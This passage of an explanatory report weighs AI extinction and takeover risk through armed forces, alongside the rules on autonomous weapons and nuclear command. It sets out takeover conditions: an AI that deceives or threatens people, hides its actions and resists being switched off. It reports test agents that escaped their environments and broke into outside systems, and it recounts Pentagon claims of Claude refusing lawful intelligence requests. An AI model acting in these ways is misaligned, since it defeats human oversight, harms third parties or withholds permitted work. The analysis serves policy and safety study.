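The 2022 model used the world population of 2010, which was 6.7 billion. Even if everyone without food dies, and the explosions kill an entirely separate group of people, the largest war leaves:

*6.7 − 5.3 − 0.4 = 1.0 billion people*

Some survivors would live in countries that could still feed their whole population. Nick Wilson of the University of Otago and the independent researcher Matt Boyd identified five: New Zealand, Australia, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. They also warn that the loss of trade could do great damage, because an island with plenty of grain can still run out of fuel, medicine and spare parts. Those shortages might end industrial life there, but they would probably not kill everyone, since people lived in Australia for tens of thousands of years without those imports.

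Michael Vermeer, who led a 2025 RAND study of extinction risk from AI, also concludes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that some people would most likely survive even if an AI system fired every warhead in the world. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

People who take extinction more seriously can reply that no model combines cold, fallout, ultraviolet radiation, disease and social collapse. As early as 1958, Robert Cutler, an adviser to President Eisenhower, wrote in a memo about a nuclear war exercise that life on the planet might be extinguished. Survivors might also never rebuild, which would be an existential outcome without extinction, but no precedent shows how likely that is. The evidence supports a real possibility of billions of deaths, but the step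 from there to extinction is the least supported in the chain.

### A million drones in a shipping container

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long warned that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. A million rifles need a million soldiers to fire them, but a handful of people could launch a million small armed drones if the drones need no pilot and no one has to approve each attack. Russell has suggested that about a million would fit in one shipping container. The attackers could select victims by age, sex or ethnicity and leave buildings standing, which nuclear weapons can't do.

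For such weapons to cause extinction, these conditions would have to hold:

1. Factories build enormous numbers of drones that can find and kill people unaided.
2. Someone decides to use them against whole populations.
3. The drones reach their victims and get past whatever protects them.
4. The attacks go on until nobody is left anywhere.

The supply for one massacre is already within reach. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, although people had to steer almost all of them. Suppose each drone has a 75% chance of killing one person:

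*a city of 1 million: 1 million ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3 million drones*

*the world: 8.2 billion ÷ 0.75 ≈ 11 billion drones*

At Ukraine's 2024 rate, building 11 billion drones would take about 5,500 years. That figure is weak grounds for scepticism because output can grow. If it doubled every year, the total would pass 11 billion in about 13 years. At $300 each, the drones would cost $3.3 trillion, roughly what the world's armed forces spend in a year.

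Range is a harder limit. A large shipping container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each of a million drones would have about 67 cubic centimetres, a little more than a hen's egg, with hardly any room for a battery. If such a drone flew for ten minutes at 10 metres a second, it would cover 6 km. Larger drones fly further, but far fewer fit in a container. Attackers could drive a container into one city, much as Ukraine hid drones in trucks near Russian airbases, but people would notice if they tried to reach every farm and fishing village on Earth this way.

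Defence would be difficult in the first hour and easier afterwards, because people would stay indoors once they knew what was happening. Jamming would not help, but a closed door, a net or a brick wall would stop a very small explosive charge. If this cut the success rate from 75% to 5%, attacking the same city would take 20 million drones instead of 1.3 million. An attacker could use bigger charges that break windows, but each truck would then carry fewer drones.

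Even very effective attacks would have to continue for a long time to kill everyone. If each round killed 90% of the people still alive, 8,200 would remain after six rounds and 820 after seven. The last rounds would be the hardest, since the survivors would be scattered and hiding, and the attackers would still need working factories after nearly all the workers had died.

Motive may be the weakest condition, because a government that wanted to destroy an enemy would normally want its own people to live. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* does list an extinction-level war, fought by people using AI that obeys them, as a danger separate from an AI takeover. Russell's argument is strong for genocide and terrorism, but it would apply to extinction only if someone or something wanted everybody dead.

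### RAND looks for a way to kill everyone

Vermeer's team at RAND consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would have that goal. They examined three familiar dangers.

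| Danger | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Catastrophic, but some people would most likely survive | Too few warheads for so many scattered people |
| Engineered diseases | A plausible extinction threat, if several pathogens together were almost 100% lethal | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable | Making a few hundred million tonnes without anyone stopping it |

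A disease that killed 99.99% of people would not be enough to cause human extinction. More than 800,000 people would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The team concluded that none of this could happen by accident. An AI system would need four things to succeed: an objective that involved extinction, control of the physical systems that create the danger, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. The study found that AI is currently unlikely to do this by itself, which is less alarming than the headline of The Sociable's summary, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

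Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes RAND's emphasis on obstacles. It argues that an AI system that has already taken control doesn't need to kill everyone quickly. The system could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext, and it could take as long as it needed to find isolated communities. The reply is convincing about what could happen after a takeover, but it has much less on how the system would take control, which is where most of RAND's obstacles are.

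Neither method that RAND considered capable of killing everyone relies on missiles, bombs or drones. If that is right, weapons would matter mainly for stopping people from interfering, for example by threatening anyone who tried to switch off a computer centre or close a chemical plant.

### Would military systems make a takeover easier?

To cause an existential outcome through the armed forces, an AI system would have to act against the wishes of the people responsible for it, gain control of military systems or of people who command them, avoid being stopped, and keep that control permanently. It would not have to kill everyone, because permanent loss of human control is also an existential outcome.

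Military deployment could help with several of these conditions:

- **Access.** A language model inside Maven would start much closer to weapons than a public chatbot does.
- **Speed.** Hasty reviews would make a misbehaving system harder to notice.
- **Pressure to remove checks.** A government that fears defeat may accept risks that a company selling office software would not, and secrecy keeps outsiders from objecting.

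There are also good reasons to think armed forces are a difficult place for an AI takeover to start. They separate important networks from the internet, although updates, contractors and portable drives can still carry software onto them. Many of their AI systems are narrow, such as the program that guides a Molniya drone, which can't plan to deceive a general. Crews check the order before a nuclear launch. Weapons also need people to load, fuel and repair them, so an AI system that captured an air base would soon run out of working aircraft if the mechanics stopped work.

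People who take this danger seriously reply that the system could pay, deceive or threaten the mechanics, and that dictators also depend on other people's labour. But each person it recruited might realise what was going on and tell others. Robots that could do the maintenance would weaken this safeguard considerably, and so would replacing support staff with machines before anyone knew how to correct the software.

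The takeover might also have no clear beginning. A researcher quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* describes two versions, a sudden "rogue AI" event and a gradual loss of human power. The researcher thinks extinction could be more likely than not. In the gradual version, officials would hand over control themselves, so keeping military networks isolated would offer no protection.

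### What the escaped test agents show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the systems of real outside organisations without permission during tests of the agents' hacking skill. In OpenAI's case, the victim announced the intrusion before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were likely responsible.

These incidents are direct evidence that developers can't always keep a capable agent inside the environment they built for it, and don't always notice immediately when it leaves. They also show that an agent can cause harm without a grand plan, for example by attacking the wrong computer because that seems to help with its task.

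The incidents don't show that an agent could seize a weapon. The agents were in tests that called for hacking, the systems they reached were civilian, and people were able to intervene afterwards. Nothing disclosed suggests that the agents were trying to disempower anyone. A classified network should be harder to enter, but if a military installs the agent there, the hardest part is already done. The incidents make the early conditions of a takeover more believable but barely change how believable the later ones are.

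### Multiplying the conditions

No one knows the probability of any condition in these chains. The numbers in this example are invented, and each is the probability that a condition holds if all the conditions above it hold.

| Condition for extinction through nuclear war | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| AI helps to cause a launch this century | 10% |
| The war spreads to many cities | 30% |
| Soot causes years of severe cooling | 50% |
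| Billions of people starve | 50% |
| Nobody survives anywhere | 0.1% |

*billions starve: 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.75%*

*extinction: 0.75% × 0.001 = 0.00075%, or about 1 in 130,000*

The risk of extinction can't be higher than the smallest probability in the chain. Even if the first four conditions were certain, the risk would be only 0.1%. If new research raised the probability of the last condition from 0.1% to 10%, the overall risk would rise a hundredfold. The fate of the last survivors is therefore the most important thing to find out for someone worried about extinction. It makes no difference to someone worried about famine, for whom preventing the launch matters far more.

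Long chains of conditions can also make a danger look smaller than it is. Suppose a takeover needs five conditions and someone gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives a takeover about a 3% chance. But a system clever enough to meet the first condition may also be good at meeting the others. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the rest has a 90% chance once the earlier ones are met, the chance of a takeover is about 33%. Two people could therefore agree about the first condition and still differ by a factor of ten on the overall risk, because one treats the conditions as independent and the other thinks the same ability would meet them all.

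### What forecasters mean by doom

The most useful forecasts come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, because participants forecast catastrophe and extinction separately. They included superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and experts on each danger. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives each group's median probability by 2100.

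| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Superforecasters' good record on elections and wars within a year or two may not carry over to events in 2100, and AI has improved enormously since 2022. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was about 54 times as likely as nuclear extinction, but an AI catastrophe was less than six times as likely as extinction from AI. The gap between these ratios fits the fact that a nuclear war eventually stops, while a hostile AI system might keep pursuing the survivors.

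In a large survey of AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5%, but the question covered both human extinction and a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, so the figure can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3%. Vermeer says forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 often fall between 0 and 10%, and he doubts they are much use for policy. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes and expert judgements, also warns of deep uncertainty in the whole field.

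More recent estimates are mostly personal and differ widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist and company founder, calls any such number a wild guess and considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some estimates cover only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. None of them isolates the role of armed forces. A forecaster who expects a laboratory accident with a virus and one who expects a captured missile force could give the same number, although keeping AI away from weapons would reduce the second danger far more than the first.

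## Which rules keep the decision with a person, and how firm are they?

Several rules already limit what armed forces may leave to a machine, including treaties, a government's orders to its own forces, a company's limits on its software, and promises between presidents. Governments argued over new rules throughout 2026. How firm a rule is depends on whom it binds, what it requires and who can waive it.

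### The law of war

The law of war binds everyone who takes part in an armed conflict, and no commander or government may waive it. Most of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, but its core rules still bind them as customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, and must treat a person as a civilian if that person's status is in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be civilian.

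Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these rules apply to autonomous weapons even though no treaty deals specifically with them. The dispute is over whether a machine's output can satisfy the rules.

Software can supply evidence for applying the rule of distinction, but a score like Lavender's does not determine a person's legal status. The treaty gives no percentage at which doubt ends, so whoever sets the threshold is making a legal judgement, perhaps without realising it.

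Proportionality is even harder for software to judge. A program can estimate that six people live next to a gun battery, but whether six deaths would be excessive depends on the military advantage of destroying the battery, which is far greater an hour before a landing on the beach below than a day afterwards. Software could weigh the deaths against the advantage only if someone had first decided how many civilian lives a given advantage is worth, and that decision is most of the legal judgement.

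The rule on precautions may sometimes favour using software. If a tool could have shown planners the 2019 note about the school at Minab, doing "everything feasible", as the rule requires, arguably included using that tool. The same rule makes a 20-second review hard to defend when the target isn't about to move.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual and the Red Cross (ICRC) agree that these duties fall on people, not on weapons, but disagree about how specific a person's judgement has to be. In the American view, a commander can make the judgement when activating a weapon, based on what it will probably encounter. The ICRC objects that commanders often can't predict or limit the effects of such weapons well enough. Anews reports that the UN human rights office also doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires.

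If a commander sends a drone to search a road that is empty of civilians and a bus arrives twenty minutes later, the commander's original judgement was sound but is now out of date. The American view is convincing for a Phalanx gun that protects one ship for a few minutes, but much less so for a V2U drone that flies 60 kilometres with no link to anyone who could call it off.

The rules are weakest in their enforcement. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them, so an honest mistake based on a bad recommendation is rarely a war crime. Most cases also depend on a country prosecuting its own soldiers. The United States, China and Russia are not members of the International Criminal Court. Their leaders pledged in November 2026 to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'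 from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon's own staff and forces. It requires them to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, though it is often read that way. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target may have exercised an appropriate level of judgement, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon hits it.

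The directive's more concrete requirements concern testing and review. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve it before development starts and again before it goes into service. Some weapons don't need this review, including automatic defences that protect crewed ships and bases while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

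A flexible standard is useful because weapons differ. A rule strict enough for a drone that hunts people might get a warship sunk if it also applied to the ship's missile defences. But it would be hard to prove that anyone had broken a rule whose main term is "appropriate". The directive also covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to Maven.

The 2023 directive replaced one from 2012, and the Pentagon can rewrite it again without a vote in Congress. Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. One law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to the directive, and another requires yearly reports on autonomous weapons. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year also requires notice of waivers. These laws make it harder to drop a safeguard quietly, but they don't prohibit any weapon.

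Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposed AI Guardrails Act would go further, forbidding the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation and from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two other bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and soldiers' skills. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. If Congress enacted any of these limits, a defence secretary could no longer remove it by rewriting an internal order.

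### Anthropic's two limits

For a time, one of the clearest limits on American military AI came from a supplier. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. By the company's account, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, then insisted on "all lawful uses" that September. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

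The second limit was fairly narrow. It applied to weapons that attack without human involvement, so it would not have stopped an analyst from using Claude to study or rank targets that a person then approved.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. The war with Iran began the next day, and US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in it. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

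Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. It also said the government was punishing it for its views and had misused a law meant for hostile foreign actors. The Pentagon replied that commanders can't depend on software that might refuse a lawful task. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the Pentagon, says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. A disagreement about a sensitive overseas operation added to the Pentagon's doubts.

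Those refusals are a problem for a military customer. But they concern intelligence work, so they are better evidence that Claude was too cautious in general than that a ban on autonomous weapons endangers operations. The Pentagon has a stronger argument in principle, that an elected government, not a company, should decide which lawful weapons its forces use. Anthropic could answer that a supplier may also decide what it sells, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. But the Pentagon's order went beyond changing suppliers, because it also covered contractors that had built Claude into their own work.

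Two courts have reached opposite results, under different laws, on designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld one designation. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the other because the law behind it requires an "adversary" who sabotages or subverts a system. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

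On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as this kind of risk.

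Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, so the September ruling still stood.

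Both cases are about what counts as a supply-chain risk, so neither will decide whether a machine may select targets. A supplier's limit binds a customer only while the customer needs that supplier, and the supplier can drop the limit at any time. The Pentagon already has agreements with three of Anthropic's competitors.

### The Geneva compromise

A treaty would bind governments instead of companies, but only the governments that join it. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol would need consensus, so any member could block it.

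The convention's review conference, held every five years, met from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. An expert group had already agreed on possible elements of an agreement, but not on its legal force. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

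The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference chose the word "develop" for the mandate because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate itself does not restrict any weapons, and an instrument could do so only after governments adopt and join it.

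The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. It also reminded governments that 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee in October to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. The 163 is not directly comparable with the 98, because a state can vote to negotiate an instrument without committing itself to a binding one. The General Assembly also can't impose a treaty on any state.

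The result is still more than campaigners got five years earlier. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations at the previous review conference, which agreed to only ten more days of talks in 2022. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct. A code is quicker to write and easier to update, and major military powers might sign it. Human Rights Watch objected that voluntary measures would allow widespread use of the weapons.

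Campaigners could also leave the consensus system. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions outside it, without waiting for the countries with the largest armies. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty is firmer than a promise, but governments may still leave one when they feel threatened.

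### Nuclear pledges

The promises about nuclear weapons are clearer in principle and weaker in law.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks for | Who can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The United States and China, politically | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Either government |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | The US government, as a statement of policy | AI must not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision takes positive human action | Congress |
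| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nobody | Human control of nuclear command systems that use AI | Any state can ignore it |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | The United States and China, politically | Human involvement in military decisions that AI makes | Either government |

The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warnings and advice that lead to it. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help interpret large streams of data. The statement doesn't rule this out. The US law has the same gap, because it protects human action in carrying out a president's decision but doesn't limit the software used to advise the president.

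Resolution 80/23 was an attempt to get the nuclear powers to go further. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Most of the world's governments therefore support the principle, but the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, voted against this version of it.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

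No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

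Even Bessent's wording is imprecise. The first half covers every military decision that AI makes, while the second covers only "major" actions. Neither government has defined "major" or "involved". An officer who clicks "accept" a hundred times an hour could count as involved, and so could a commander who launches a drone and then stops watching it. Taken literally, the first half might forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically at a missile, which neither navy is likely to accept.

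Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. The two governments had agreed in September on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, which official texts from both sides confirm (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They were due to settle the channel's details at APEC, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

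Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin. The three declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, again without a timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept a successor because the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, many times China's arsenal.

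Some experts have proposed more precise rules. In the US–China expert dialogue that The Straits Times described, Tianjiao Jiang suggested that both governments forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both sides mean the same thing by it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command network or vital infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

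### Safeguards that would give a pledge content

A government can make its own systems safer without its rival's consent. It could begin with a nuclear fail-safe review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes this as a regular, independent check for ways that nuclear weapons could be used by accident or without authorisation. The organisation argues that a promise of human control isn't enough when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or have to rely on them to keep up.

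A review that took AI seriously would list every program that affects warning, planning or communications. For each, the reviewers would ask what happens if its output is wrong or missing, and whether officers can still see the original data. They would have to drop some old assumptions, such as that a system behaves as its designers intended and that everything that matters can be tested. Their report would probably be secret, so outsiders would not know whether the government had acted on it.

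Two-person rules already protect parts of the nuclear system by requiring two authorised people to act together, so that neither a rogue officer nor a stolen code is enough. To keep this protection, a military must never let a program count as one of the two. The rule does little against false information, though, because two officers who see the same false data will probably make the same mistake. In the United States, it also doesn't apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the president can make alone.

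A one-way data link is a physical barrier with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no return path. A warning network could send radar data through the link to an AI program for analysis, and nothing from the program could travel back through it. An engineer can check this by looking at the hardware, without understanding the program. However, the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it may have to send everything several times. The link also can't stop someone from carrying in software on a portable drive, or an officer from believing a bad assessment.

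After an incident, one government could use a hotline to tell the other that an intrusion was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. The China specialist Carla Freeman says Chinese officials won't communicate until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. A hotline for AI incidents would need duty officers who can send a simple message, such as "we are looking into this", without asking anyone first. A guilty government could send the same message to gain time, so a hotline works better alongside some evidence.

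Audit logs could provide that evidence. A log of what an AI system did is useful only if nobody can quietly rewrite it afterwards. One method uses a hash, a short string of characters that a formula calculates from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters the file. Each new entry in the log includes the hash of everything before it:

*hash of entry 2 = H(entry 2, hash of entry 1)*

*hash of entry 3 = H(entry 3, hash of entry 2)*

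If someone later changes entry 1, all the following hashes change. A military could give its rival the latest hash every day, which would reveal nothing about the contents. After an incident, it could show the relevant part of the log, and the rival could check that nobody had edited it since the hash was shared. This wouldn't prove that the log was complete or accurate when the system wrote it, but the military would find it harder to invent a convenient story afterwards.

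### Why software limits are hard to check

Arms-control inspectors are used to checking large objects, such as missile silos, that take years to build. New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and a combined 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. A rule that a pilot must approve a drone's attacks would be harder to inspect, because a soldier can remove the approval step with a software update.

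Suppose a country has 10,000 drones and secretly puts banned software on 5% of them. If inspectors check 60 drones at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

*1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%*

An inspection can only establish what software the drones have at the time, and a country could install different software the day after the inspectors leave. It would also be reluctant to let them study the code, because an enemy who knows how a drone recognises a tank can design a better decoy.

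Partial verification is more realistic, and could cover some things that are slower or harder to change:

- Connections. Inspectors could trace the cables at a launch centre and confirm that no AI system can send it commands, at least on the day of the visit.
- Hardware. A weapon could need a separate electronic part that arms the warhead only after a coded signal from a person. Removing the part would take work on every weapon.
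- Versions. Each side could deposit the hash of its approved software, and inspectors could check that a chosen weapon still runs that version. They would not learn what the software does unless both sides also agreed on a test.
- Wreckage. Investigators can examine weapons after an attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, though by then people may be dead.

It would be much better to start inspections with nuclear launch centres than with drones. The American Minuteman missiles have only 45 underground launch centres, while a country at war can build millions of drones. Even so, the political obstacles are large. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, although the treaty had almost six years left.
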